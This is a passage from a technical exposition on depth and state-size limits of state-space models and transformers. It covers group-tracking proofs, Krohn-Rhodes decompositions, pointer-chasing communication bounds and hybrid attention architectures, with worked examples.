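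### Why one layer handles only Abelian groups

The added term $b$ lets a single layer make updates that depend on order. For example, "double, then add one" differs from "add one, then double". The proof has to show that this order dependence does not help. Without $b$, the result would be obvious, because the order of the factors would not matter.

Since $A$ is diagonal, each coordinate evolves independently. A token acts on a coordinate by $h \mapsto \lambda h + b$. If $\lambda \ne 1$, the point $c = b/(1-\lambda)$ is fixed, and $n$ repetitions of the token take $h$ to $c + \lambda^n(h-c)$. The coordinate contracts towards $c$ if $|\lambda|<1$ and expands away from it if $|\lambda|>1$. If $|\lambda|=1$ but $\lambda \ne 1$, it rotates about $c$ by a fixed angle at each step. If $\lambda=1$, it shifts by $b$ at each step, or stays constant if $b=0$.

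Suppose some token $x$ makes the coordinate contract. Because the group is finite, there are arbitrarily large $n$ with $x^n=e$. If we insert $n$ copies of $x$ after every original token, the copies multiply to $e$, so the model must still give the same answers. But for large enough $n$, the coordinate has converged to $c$ by each readout, up to rounding, regardless of the earlier tokens. The model therefore works just as well with that coordinate replaced by a constant.

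Expansion and drift also lead to a constant, because Shakerinava and colleagues assume that any number past some threshold overflows to one fixed value, "infinity".

The remaining case is rotations. Suppose two tokens rotate the same coordinate about different centres, for example by half a turn each, the first about 0 and the second about 1. The first takes $h$ to $-h$, and the second takes $-h$ to $h+2$. Together they produce a drift, which makes the coordinate useless by the same argument as for a single token.

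For other angles, the published proof picks a power of each token so that the two turns cancel. Such powers don't always exist. No power of a half turn cancels a power of a third of a turn unless both are trivial, and $S_3$ has elements of exactly these two orders. A commutator closes the gap. Turn about the first centre, then about the second, then undo the first turn and then the second, in each case by repeating the token until it completes the circle (or comes as close as the precision requires). The net effect is a shift of length

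$$|1-\lambda_1|\,|1-\lambda_2|\,|c_1-c_2|,$$

which is never zero if the centres differ.

So in every useful coordinate, all tokens rotate the state $h$ about the same centre. When $h$ is measured from that centre, a token $x$ multiplies it by $\lambda(x)$. The order of these multiplications doesn't matter, so the sequences $a, b, e$ and $b, a, e$, run from the same initial state, produce the same final state. The readout also receives the last token, which is $e$ in both runs, so the model must give the same answer for both, and $ab=ba$.

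The other direction is easy because every finite Abelian group is a product of cyclic groups, and one complex coordinate can track each cyclic factor. For addition modulo 60, the token $m$ rotates the coordinate by $m/60$ of a full turn. The input 51, 20, 4, 49 gives the running sums 51, 11, 15, 4.

In ordinary Mamba, coordinates can only contract, drift or stay fixed, so the model cannot track any group with more than one element, however many layers it has. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, had already proved this for parity.

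### Peeling off layers and putting them back

The proof for $k$ layers starts by simplifying every layer in the same way, except that the centre of a rotation in a higher layer may now depend on the states of the layers below.

The rest of the proof removes one layer at a time, starting at the bottom. At finite precision the model has finitely many states, so some input drives it into a set of states that it never leaves and in which every state can lead to every other. For a first-layer state $u$, let $D(u)$ be the set of answers that the model can give while its first layer is in $u$. Any two of these sets are either equal or disjoint. If $D(u)$ and $D(v)$ both contain $g$, then some string of tokens leads from $u$ with answer $g$ to $v$ with answer $g$, and its tokens must multiply to $e$. If the model reads the same string starting from $u$ with some other answer $g'$, the first layer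 again goes to $v$, since nothing above influences it, and the answer is still $g'$ because the tokens multiply to $e$. So $D(u)$ is contained in $D(v)$, and the reverse holds by the same argument.

These sets divide $G$ into classes. The class that contains $e$ is a subgroup, $G_{k-1}$, and the other classes are its cosets. Rotations in the first layer commute, so the strings $a, n, a^{-1}$ and $n, a, a^{-1}$ leave it in the same state. The first string multiplies to $ana^{-1}$ and the second to $n$, so if $n$ belongs to $G_{k-1}$, then so does $ana^{-1}$, which makes the subgroup normal. Similarly, $ab$ and $ba$ are always in the same class, which makes the quotient Abelian.

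We now restrict the input to strings that return the first layer to one chosen state. The products of such strings are exactly the elements of $G_{k-1}$. Each string acts as one token for the upper $k-1$ layers, so those layers track $G_{k-1}$ by themselves, and the argument repeats. After $k$ rounds, no layer is left to separate two elements, so the remaining group must be $\{e\}$.

The converse reverses these steps. Let $N = G_{k-1}$, and pick one representative $w_a$ from each coset $a$. The first layer stores the coset and the upper layers store an element of $N$. If the current state is $n'w_{a'}$ and the token is $w_a n$, the new state is

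$$n'w_{a'}\cdot w_a n = n'\,\kappa\, w_{a'a}, \qquad \kappa = w_{a'}\,w_a\,n\,w_{a'a}^{-1}.$$

The correction $\kappa$ lies in $N$, because $w_{a'}w_an$ and $w_{a'a}$ are in the same coset of $N$. The first layer tracks an Abelian group, updating its state from $a'$ to $a'a$. The upper layers track $N$, with $\kappa$ as their input token.

Everything depends on $\kappa$ containing $a'$, so that the first layer's state decides how the upper layers treat the token.

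### Three cups with two layers

Write the state of the cups as $r^m s^h$ and each token as $s^\alpha r^\beta$. Their product is $r^m s^{h+\alpha} r^\beta$. Moving $r^\beta$ to the left past a swap reverses it, so the two layers do the following:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \pmod 2, \qquad m \leftarrow m + (-1)^h \beta \pmod 3,$$

where the second update uses the new $h$. In the SSM, the first layer is an ordinary parity layer, whose sign gives $h$. The second layer holds a point on the unit circle and turns it by $\beta$ thirds of a circle, in a direction that depends on the first layer's sign.

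The short program that swaps x with y, y with z, and x with y again consists of the tokens $s$, $sr$ and $s$.

| Token | $\alpha$, $\beta$ | New $h$ | New $m$ | x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| $s$ | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 2 |
| $sr$ | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 2, 0 |
| $s$ | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 |

After $s$ followed by $sr$, the state is $r$. In the opposite order, $sr$ first sets $h$ to 1 and $m$ to $-1$, which is 2 modulo 3. Then $s$ sets $h$ back to 0 and leaves $m$ unchanged. The result is $r^2$, the arrangement 2, 0, 1, which matches swapping by hand. A single diagonal layer would have to produce the same result for both orders.

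The whole solution needs two numbers, one of them complex. When Shakerinava and colleagues trained two-layer models from ordinary starting weights, the models did not learn it.

### A hierarchy without a last level

A strict depth hierarchy needs groups of every derived length, which nested swaps can generate. For example, four cups can be arranged in two pairs, one in front of the other, with two allowed moves, swapping the pairs and swapping the two cups in the front pair. These moves generate a group with eight elements. One layer stores which pair is in front. A second layer stores the order within each pair and applies each incoming swap to the pair currently in front. The next group uses two such sets of four and adds a move that swaps the sets, and later groups repeat this doubling.

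Algebraists call each such step a wreath product. An element is a pair $(f,n)$, where $n$ records whether the halves have changed places and $f$ records what happened within each half. To combine $(f_1,n_1)$ with a later $(f_2,n_2)$, one multiplies $n_1$ by $n_2$, rearranges the entries of $f_2$ according to $n_1$, and combines them one by one with the entries of $f_1$. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) describes the product as one automaton that feeds its state to another. Stacked layers have a similar structure, and *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) represents a whole stack of recurrent layers as an iterated wreath product.

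Let $W_k$ be the group with $k$ levels of swaps, acting on $2^k$ cups. Its derived length is at most $k$, because we can remove the levels one by one and the swaps within a level commute. It is also at least $k$, by induction. In $W_{k+1}$, let $g$ be any element that acts only on the front half, and let $\tau$ swap the halves. The commutator $g\tau g^{-1}\tau^{-1}$ acts as $g$ on the front half and as $g^{-1}$ on the other. No commutator swaps the halves, so we can restrict the commutator subgroup to the front half, where it gives all of $W_k$. The commutator subgroup therefore has derived length at least $k$, so $W_{k+1}$ has derived length at least $k+1$.

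So $k+1$ layers can track $W_{k+1}$ and $k$ layers can't. Extra width does not compensate for the missing layer, though it did for linear RNNs. But the groups grow very fast. $W_1$ to $W_4$ have 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 elements, and for $W_{10}$, which has 1,024 cups, the tenth layer alone has to store 512 bits. The theorem is informative about the difference between one layer and three, but it doesn't settle whether a 41st layer would matter on any task of practical size.

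### Real factors and the binary counter

How many layers a group needs also depends on the factors that a layer can use. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) extended Mamba's factors to the range from −1 to 1. This allows a half turn, which is multiplication by −1, and so makes parity possible. Quarter turns are still impossible because they require multiplying by $i$, which is not a real number.

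On the input 1, 1, 1, and so on, a layer with real factors multiplies its state by the same real number at every step. Grazzi and colleagues proved that, after rounding, such a layer ends up alternating between at most two values, so it cannot count modulo 4. A second layer then receives an input that repeats every two steps. Its combined factor over those two steps is again a real number, possibly negative, so its state repeats after at most four steps. Each further layer can double the period again. With $L$ layers, the period is at most $2^L$, so the model cannot count modulo $2^{L+1}$. The period is always a power of two, so no number of layers can count modulo 3.

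Two layers reach a period of four in the way a binary counter does:

| Number of 1s so far | First layer (ones) | Second layer (twos) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first layer flips at every 1. The second flips whenever the first has just gone back to 0, which is the carry of ordinary addition. This carry is the correction $\kappa$ from the general construction. The group $C_4$ has the normal subgroup $\{0,2\}$ with cosets represented by 0 and 1, and since $1+1 = 2+0$, the correction is 2.

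A single layer with complex factors can count modulo 4 by rotating its state a quarter turn for each count. Counting modulo 2, 4, 8 and so on forms a strict depth hierarchy for layers with real factors, whereas one layer with complex factors is enough for any of these tasks. Layers with real factors cannot track $S_3$ at any depth, because that would require counting shifts modulo 3.

### Automata that forget

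Every element of a group has an inverse, so groups describe only systems with reversible moves. Most finite automata also have moves that destroy information. One example is a reset, a token that leads to the same state whatever the state was before, like the "off" button of a lamp.

In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a cascade of basic parts can simulate any finite automaton. Each part receives the token and the states of the parts before it. A part is either a simple group, which has no normal subgroups except itself and $\{e\}$, or a flip-flop, which holds one bit and can set it to 0, set it to 1, or leave it unchanged. *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata* (2020) presents the theorem as a generalization of the Jordan–Hölder decomposition of finite groups, which is similar to prime factorization for whole numbers. *Effective Theories for Circuits and Automata* (2011)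 points out that there are many simple groups, but the flip-flop is the only basic part that destroys information.

A diagonal SSM layer implements a flip-flop by multiplying its state by 0 for the two "set" commands and by 1 for "leave". Multiplying by 0 is the strongest possible contraction. Contraction was useless for tracking groups because it erases the past, but a "set" command must erase the previous state.

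Sarrof and colleagues give a two-layer example. The input alternates between instructions and bits. A bit after "write" is to be stored, a bit after "ignore" doesn't count, and after "read" the model has to produce the last stored bit. The first layer stores the latest instruction, and the second overwrites its bit only if that instruction was "write". (The short convolution in actual Mamba layers, which mixes in the last few tokens, can probably do the first layer's work, and a one-layer Mamba did learn the task.)

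They also proved that SSMs with non-negative factors, at finite precision, can model a regular language if and only if it is star-free. Star-free languages are those whose automata contain no groups, and *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023) uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to show that such automata can be built from flip-flops alone. Mamba can therefore model these automata, but not those whose decomposition requires groups.

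The AUSSM is a diagonal SSM whose factors all lie on the unit circle. It can track every Abelian group with one layer, but it can't reset its state, because multiplying by these factors only rotates the state and rotations are reversible. *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs* (2025) alternates AUSSM and Mamba layers and proves that this combination recognizes every regular language whose automaton contains only solvable groups. Layers that allow both kinds of factor cover the same automata, by the argument that Shakerinava and colleagues sketch.

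The number of layers needed is less certain when the cascade includes resets. In a standard cascade, each part receives the states of earlier parts from before the current token, whereas an SSM layer passes on its state after the update. With groups this makes no difference, since the old state can be recovered from the new one and the token. A reset erases the old state, so the stack may need an extra layer to hold it. The general bounds are also very loose. Grazzi and colleagues, who use a richer type of layer, need up to $2^{|Q|}$ layers for an automaton with $|Q|$ states, and conjecture that a number proportional to $|Q|$ would be enough.

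### Bounded lengths, rounding and readouts

The theorem's limits depend on requiring the model to be exact at every length. The proof repeatedly inserts strings that multiply to $e$, and these can be very long. If a coordinate contracts by a factor of 0.999 with each repetition, the effect of earlier inputs takes about 17,000 repetitions to fall below the rounding error of a 32-bit number. On inputs of a few hundred tokens, a coordinate that the proof discards may still be useful.

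Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* that if the sequence length is at most $T$ and the arithmetic is exact, about $\log_2 T + 1$ layers suffice for any finite group, including $A_5$. For $T=128$, that is eight layers. However, the state in their construction grows roughly as $n^T/T$ for $n$ different tokens. With only two tokens and $T=20$, the underlying formula already gives about 111,000 dimensions. This is far too large to be practical, though it is only a worst-case bound.

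Their approximation result is more encouraging. They show that, for systems no fixed depth can track exactly, the error of $k$ layers over a short stretch of input scales as $\epsilon^{2^k}$, where $\epsilon<1$ measures how strongly the input acts on the state during that stretch. Each added layer squares $\epsilon^{2^k}$, but over longer inputs the errors of successive stretches can add up.

Exact arithmetic also weakens the lower bound. The maps $h \mapsto \lambda h + b$ on one coordinate form a group of derived length two, since they combine multiplication with addition. Heo and colleagues can therefore show only that $k$ diagonal layers have derived length at most $2k$, which does not exclude tracking $S_4$ with two layers. They conjecture that, even with exact arithmetic, for every $k$ there is some system of derived length $k+1$ that $k$ layers cannot track. Finite precision removes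 the contribution of $b$, which lowers the bound for groups from $2k$ to $k$.

The theorem of Shakerinava and colleagues allows any readout, so it holds only if finite precision also limits the size of numbers. Sarrof and colleagues limit the number of bits after the binary point but not before it. Under that definition, a single layer could again store the whole input in base-3 digits, this time as one large integer ($h \leftarrow 3h + x$), and an arbitrary readout could use it to track any group, including $A_5$. Sarrof and colleagues avoid this problem because their layers normalize the state before reading it. They also note that it is very hard for the usual nonlinearities to extract even the parity of a large count.

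Given that cap, allowing arbitrary readouts strengthens the negative half of the theorem, because no feedforward network between the layers, however large, could make up for having too few layers. Arbitrary readouts matter little for the positive half, because a finite group requires only a finite table of corrections $\kappa$. For $S_3$, the table is a sign times $\beta$.

Rounding is more of a concern for the constructions. Grazzi and colleagues call a construction finite-precision if all the values it uses come from some finite set of numbers, but actual number formats may not include those values. A third of a turn involves $\sqrt3/2$, which no binary format stores exactly. In 32-bit arithmetic each step is off by roughly one part in ten million, so in the worst case a layer that adds modulo 60 could misread its position after several hundred thousand tokens. Half turns and quarter turns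 don't have this error because they use only 1, −1, $i$ and $-i$.

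## Proofs from communication limits for state-space models

The group-theoretic limits apply to diagonal models that must be right on inputs of every length. Another way to prove limits on SSMs is to count the bits that must pass between different parts of the input. This method works at a fixed input length, allows some wrong answers, covers models with full matrices, and shows how large a state a shallow model would need. Zubić and colleagues used it to prove their depth hierarchy for function composition.

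As before, the input is a starting value, here called $a$, followed by the tables in the order they are used. With $K$ functions $f_1$ to $f_K$ and $N$ entries per table, the input has $1+KN$ tokens. Each layer keeps $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each. Its matrix, added vector and readout may depend in any way on the layer's input, the position and the total length, so the limits hold even for models with separate weights for every length.

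### One layer and one table

A single small layer fails even at $K=1$. The token $a$ puts the layer into one of $N$ states, and the table then acts on that state as one affine map, $h \mapsto Ah+u$, which consists of $d^2+d$ numbers. If two tables with the same last entry gave the same map, the model would answer alike for both and get one of them wrong. (The readout sees the last entry directly, so that entry doesn't count.) There are $N^{N-1}$ tables with a given last entry, and therefore

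$$(d^2+d)\,p \ge (N-1)\log_2 N.$$

For $N=1000$ this is about 10,000 bits. Two layers can do the same task with one 11-bit number each, by a construction described below.

In *Limits of Deep Learning*, Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this that allows for errors, for one layer and two functions. If $(d^2+d)p$ is below half of $N\log_2 N$, the layer gives a wrong answer with probability at least 1/6 when the second table is random. They conjectured that any constant number of layers would still fail on repeated composition. The simple counting argument can't prove the conjecture, because a second layer receives the first layer's output at every token and so can already have $a$ while it reads the table.

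### Pointer chasing

Communication complexity is the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute a result when each holds only part of the input. Each person can do any amount of computation, because only the bits exchanged are counted.

In the pointer-chasing game, Alice holds a table $f_A$ and Bob holds a table $f_B$, each with $N$ entries between 1 and $N$. They start at 1, look it up in Alice's table, look up the result in Bob's, and keep alternating for $k$ steps. They must say whether the last value is odd or even.

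This takes little communication with $k$ messages, since each message just gives the next value, but much more with $k-1$. When $k=3$, Alice sends $f_A(1)$, Bob replies with the entry at that position in his table, and Alice looks that up in hers and announces the answer. With only two messages, Bob has to announce the answer. Alice must then use her only message to tell him about her whole table, because she doesn't know which entry his table will lead to. She could send $N$ bits, one for each entry, to say whether it is odd or even.

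Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, proved that with $k-1$ messages and an error probability of at most 1/3, the players need

$$\Omega\left(\frac{N}{k}+k\right)$$

bits in total, where $\Omega(x)$ means at least some constant times $x$. The division by $k$ comes from allowing errors. In a protocol by Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson, the players begin by revealing about $10N/k$ random entries of each table. A chain of $k$ lookups will probably hit one of these entries, which saves a message.

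Viola (2025), in *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma*, gives a short proof that players who must always answer correctly need at least $N/8$ bits to solve pointer chasing, whatever $k$ is.

### From layers to messages

The game connects to SSMs through $K$ players in a row who together simulate the model. Each player holds the table of one function, and player 1 also holds $a$.

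The players could simulate the model from left to right, with player 1 running every layer on her tokens and passing the states to player 2, who continues. This takes $K-1$ sequential messages, which are enough to solve the task directly, so no contradiction would follow. The affine update allows a simulation with fewer rounds, which would contradict the pointer-chasing bound.

The players handle one layer per round. At the start of round $\ell$, each player knows the outputs of layer $\ell-1$ on her own tokens, which determine every matrix and added vector that layer $\ell$ uses there. She combines these into a single map $h \mapsto Ah+u$ and sends it to all later players. The map doesn't depend on the layer's state at the start of her block, so all the players can send at the same time. Each player then applies the earlier players' maps to the layer's initial state to get the state at the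 start of her block. From that state, she runs layer $\ell$ over her tokens to get the outputs she needs for the next round.

The players can therefore simulate an $L$-layer SSM using messages of $c = (d^2+d)p$ bits, and player $K$ knows the model's answer after $L$ rounds.

In the two-party version, Alice plays all the odd-numbered players and Bob plays all the even-numbered ones. We set $a=1$ and give every odd player the table $f_A$ and every even player the table $f_B$, so composing the $K$ functions is the same as chasing a pointer for $K$ steps.

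Alice and Bob can also use fewer messages by combining rounds. Alice sends her part of round 1. Bob already knows his own part of round 1, so he can now work out his part of round 2, and he sends both. Alice replies with her parts of rounds 2 and 3, and so on. $L$ rounds then take $L+1$ messages instead of $2L$. Without this saving, the proof would apply only to chains about twice as long as the model is deep.

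Two conditions remain. The pointer-chasing bound requires at most $K-1$ messages, and the last speaker must be the one who plays player $K$, which is the case when $K-L$ is odd. The smallest $K$ that meets both conditions is $L+3$. The total communication is at most $(L+1)Kc$ bits, so

$$d^2p = \Omega\left(\frac{N}{(L+1)K^2}\right) \qquad \text{for } K \ge L+3 \text{ and } K-L \text{ odd}.$$

For $K=L+3$ this becomes $d^2p = \Omega(N/L^3)$. The parity condition weakens the result only slightly, because a longer chain is at least as hard as a shorter one (the extra function could be the identity).

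The paper lists as an open problem whether the $N/L^3$ bound can be raised to $N/L^2$. Viola's bound already gives $N/L^2$ for a deterministic model that must always be correct. The messages total at most $LKc$ bits and must total at least about $N/8$, so $d^2p = \Omega(N/L^2)$ at $K=L+3$.

The proof has a gap where it counts $p$ bits for each number in a combined map. That count is correct if the arithmetic wraps around, as with integers modulo $2^p$. But in floating-point arithmetic, a product of a thousand $p$-bit factors usually needs more than $p$ bits, and rounding after every token makes the update slightly non-affine. As it stands, the theorem doesn't cover ordinary rounding.

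### A pipeline of lookups

Zubić and colleagues also constructed a model with $K+1$ layers that composes $K$ functions exactly. Each layer stores one number ($d=1$) of about $\log_2 N$ bits.

Layer 1 stores $a$. As the model reads the table of $f_1$, layer 1 compares $a$ with each position in the table, passes on the entry at position $a$, and outputs 0 for the others. Layer 2 sums what it receives during that table, so it ends up storing $f_1(a)$. During the table of $f_2$, layer 1 passes every token on unchanged, layer 2 compares, and layer 3 sums. With each further table, the comparison and the sum each move up one layer.

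Take $N=3$, the starting value 2 and the tables (3, 1, 2), (3, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 2).

| Token | Entry | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | start | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $f_1(1)$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $f_1(2)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $f_1(3)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $f_2(1)$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | $f_2(2)$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | $f_2(3)$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | $f_3(1)$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
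| 3 | $f_3(2)$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | $f_3(3)$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The answer is 2. The state updates only load, add and hold. The readouts do all the comparing, and they also receive the exact position in the table. Zubić and colleagues note that gradient descent may have trouble finding such a readout, and they don't claim that S4 or Mamba could implement it.

Together, the construction and the bound separate $L$ layers from $L+4$ and leave the three depths in between undecided. At least part of this gap comes from the proof method. In the game with $K$ players, $L$ rounds are enough for $L+1$ functions, because each round can pass one value along the row, so a proof through this game can't cover chains of that length or shorter. The direct count for a single layer gives a tighter result, separating one layer from two. It seems likely that $K$ functions require $K+1$ layers, but a proof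 would have to divide the input differently.

### Why the update has to be affine

A single recurrent layer whose update can be any function can do what an SSM layer cannot, and compare its stored value with its position in the table. It composes all $K$ functions with about $3\log_2 N$ bits, or 30 bits for $N=1000$. These hold the value to look up, the position, and the entry it has found, which becomes the next value to look up when the table ends. (Zubić and colleagues use this method for SSMs that generate tokens while they are still reading the input.)

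The depth hierarchy for this task thus follows from the affine update. With an arbitrary update, the players' simulation fails in the first round, because a player who doesn't know the incoming state would have to describe what her block does to each possible state. For $N$ possible states this takes $N\log_2 N$ bits, as many as the table itself.

The order of the input matters just as much. If the table comes first and the value to look up comes last, a recurrent model must store the whole table, whatever its update rule. In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) proved that the states of all the model's layers together must hold at least $N\log_2 N$ bits, so extra layers help only by adding storage.

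*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives an earlier bound that also covers recurrent networks with arbitrary updates. The task is to start at the last token and make $k$ lookups, each at an earlier position. A recurrent network needs at least $k$ layers or a width of order $N/k^6$, where $N$ is the input length. The theorem doesn't show that $k$ layers are enough, and the memory count suggests that they aren't unless their states are large.

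### How large the tables have to be

In a diagonal SSM, a block's map consists of $d$ factors and $d$ added numbers, so the messages shrink to $2dp$ bits. The last player doesn't have to send anything, which leaves $L(K-1)$ such messages. By Viola's bound, an always-correct diagonal model with $L$ layers is then impossible once $N$ exceeds roughly

$$8 \cdot L(K-1) \cdot 2dp.$$

A layer with 5,120 channels of 16 numbers each has $d = 81{,}920$, which is realistic for a model with a few billion parameters. The table below uses $p=16$ and $K=L+3$.

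| Layers | Numbers per layer | Bits per message | Table size at which the bound applies | Input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 512 | 33,000 | 164,000 tokens |
| 4 | 81,920 | 2.6 million | 500 million | 3.5 billion tokens |
| 64 | 81,920 | 2.6 million | 89 billion | 5.9 trillion tokens |

So for a 64-layer model of ordinary width, the theorem rules out nothing at any practical input length. The figures rise if the model may be wrong a third of the time. Mao and colleagues give no explicit constant for this case, but in their 2024 paper Zubić and colleagues quote an older bound by Amir Yehudayoff of $N/(2000k) - 2k\log N$ bits. With that bound, the last row rises to about 1.5 quadrillion entries.

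These thresholds are probably far above the table sizes at which such models fail. For one layer of the large model, the direct count applies from about 152,000 entries. The multi-layer bound is looser because of its constants and because it counts every message in every round. The theorem does establish that, at fixed depth, the state required in a diagonal model must grow in proportion to $N$.

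The result also covers only one family of tasks. Extending it to another multi-step problem requires translating pointer chasing or function composition into that problem without reordering the input or lengthening it too much. Zubić and colleagues say they know of no general translation of this kind.

### $d^2$ or $d$

For full matrices, there is a gap between the two halves of the result. The lower bound is on $d^2p$, but a layer's state holds only $dp$ bits. For a million table entries, a bound on $d^2p$ permits a state of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, whereas the same bound on $dp$ would require tens of thousands or more. Zubić and colleagues leave open whether $dp$ can replace $d^2p$ in the bound, or whether some task needs $d^2p$.

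Looking up an entry in one table is such a task for a single layer. Suppose the table has $N=100$ entries in ten rows and ten columns. The first token marks the column of $a$ by setting one of ten numbers to 1, and stores the row of $a$ in another number. Ten more numbers hold sums, one for each row. The table entry in row $r$ and column $c$ adds its value times the $c$-th column number to the $r$-th sum. At the end, the sums contain the column of $a$, and the readout picks the sum for the stored row.

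Each step is linear in the state, with a matrix that depends on the token and its position. The layer needs $2\sqrt N+1$ numbers for $N$ entries, which is 21 numbers for 100 entries and 2,001 numbers of 20 bits each for a million. A diagonal layer would need about 500,000 such numbers for a million entries by the direct count.

A full matrix can therefore use its $d^2$ entries to pass on more information about a table than the state could store. This works for only one table, because picking the row is a nonlinear step, and a layer can't apply a nonlinear step to its own state partway through the input. The question is still open for chains of $L+3$ functions. It doesn't arise for diagonal SSMs, because their lower bound is already a bound on $dp$, and the pipeline of lookups is itself diagonal.

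### Adding attention layers

Many recent language models are hybrids that combine a few attention layers with many recurrent ones. An attention layer can directly look up a table entry from earlier in the input, but its memory grows with the input.

A hybrid of recurrent and attention layers can do more than either type of layer alone. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves this for a task in which the model must follow a series of swaps among several pointers and then return the value that one of them points to. Recurrent layers with negative factors can track the swaps, and attention can fetch the value. Recurrent layers alone can't solve the task, and neither can a transformer, assuming a standard conjecture about Boolean circuits. It is not known whether switching between the two types of layer more than once adds further power.

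Lookups that depend on one another remain difficult. Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026), in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, studied a block with one attention layer and any number of recurrent layers before and after it, again with arbitrary updates. The model reads the tables of the functions $f_1, \ldots, f_m$, then a value $x$, and must compute $f_1(f_2(\cdots f_m(x)\cdots))$. Even for two functions with $n$ entries each, the product of width, precision and number of layers must be at least of order $\sqrt n$.

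The proof uses a game with three players, each of whom sees all but one of $f_1$, $f_2$ and $x$. The player who can't see $x$ speaks first, then the one who can't see $f_2$, and the one who can't see $f_1$ gives the answer. By a known theorem, this game requires $\Omega(\sqrt n)$ bits of communication. To simulate the block, the first player runs it on $f_1$ and $f_2$ and sends the recurrent states where the others will need them. The second player works out how strongly $x$ attends to each entry of $f_1$ and sends the weighted sum of the values and the sum of the weights. The third player adds the corresponding sums for the rest of the input and finishes the computation.

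The formal theorem can't be quite right, because it counts only the recurrent layers after the attention layer. The third player also needs the state of every recurrent layer before the attention layer, and enough of those layers could store both tables. The bound holds if the product includes those earlier layers.

Ye and colleagues had already proved a limit for hybrids with several attention layers. A model with $L-1$ attention layers, each followed by up to $2^{3L^2}$ recurrent layers, can't solve a variant of $L$-function composition if the product of its number of heads, width and precision is at most $n^{2^{-4L-2}}$, where $n$ is now the input length. For $L=2$ the exponent is 1/1024, so the limit reaches 2 only when the input has $2^{1024}$ tokens, which makes it irrelevant to real inputs. The newer bound covers only one attention layer but is far stronger there, since $\sqrt n$ is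 1,000 for tables with a million entries.

Eitan and colleagues also propose a remedy. Their model records which earlier tokens each token attends to most, and later layers can follow these links for several hops. Suppose $f_1$ is (3, 1, 2), $f_2$ is (3, 2, 2) and $x=1$. The token $x$ links to the first entry of $f_2$, which is 3. That entry links to the third entry of $f_1$, which is 2, the correct answer. The model computes the links for all the table entries in the same attention layer, before $x$ appears, and afterwards only has to follow the chain.

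With $m$ hops, a block with a single attention layer can compose $m$ functions at width $4m+7$ and a precision of order $\log n$. Composing $m+1$ functions with $m$ hops requires a capacity of order $n^{1/(m+1)}$, where capacity is the product of width, precision, number of hops and number of links followed. This gives a strict hierarchy in the number of hops, with the number of attention layers fixed at one. The bound weakens quickly as chains get longer. For four functions and a million entries, $n^{1/4}$ is about 32, and even a very small model has more capacity than that.

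In training, the hierarchy appeared at much smaller sizes. Eitan and colleagues trained single blocks on tables of 25 to 30 entries. With four hops, the block reached 100% accuracy on chains of one to four functions. With three hops, it was almost perfect on three functions but only 28% accurate on four. A conventional hybrid, with layers of Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent type) after the attention layer, scored 82%, 26%, 14% and 8% on chains of one, two, three and four functions. The lower bounds can hardly explain these failures, since $\sqrt{30}$ is less than 6 and the blocks had a width of 16. Training more likely failed to find weights that would have worked.

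## Proofs for transformers that must compose functions

A bit-counting argument also proves limits on models made only of attention layers. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single layer cannot compose two functions on $n$ values if $H(d+1)p$ is below $n\log_2 n$. Here $H$ is the number of heads (parallel copies of the attention formula, each with its own queries, keys and values), $d$ is the number of coordinates per head, and $p$ is the number of bits of precision for each number. The last token receives at most $H(d+1)p$ bits about the second function, and must receive them before the first function's output is available.

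This argument doesn't apply to two layers, because the second layer can use the first result to pick an entry from the second table. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, by Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu, uses a harder task and a different proof to cover any constant number of layers. Their theorem is about decoders, which are transformers with causal attention, like nearly all current language models. It separates models whose depths differ by one layer, whereas the result for SSMs needs a difference of several layers. A decoder with $L$ layers can solve the task only if $Hdp$ grows as a power of the input length $n$, but one with $L+1$ layers can solve it with a constant number of heads and a power of $\log n$ for everything else.

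### A query at the end of the input

The task differs from the one for SSMs in two ways. The tables come in reverse order, so the function to apply last stands first in the input, and a query at the very end determines which part of each table counts. There is a starting value $i_0$, a list of tables $z_1,\dots,z_L$ and a query $w=(w_1,\dots,w_{L-1})$. The model has to compute

$$i_1 = z_1(i_0), \qquad i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\, i_\ell) \quad \text{for } \ell = 1,\dots,L-1,$$

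and output $i_L$. The input lists $z_L,\dots,z_1$, then $i_0$, then $w$, with one token for each table entry and a single token for the whole query.

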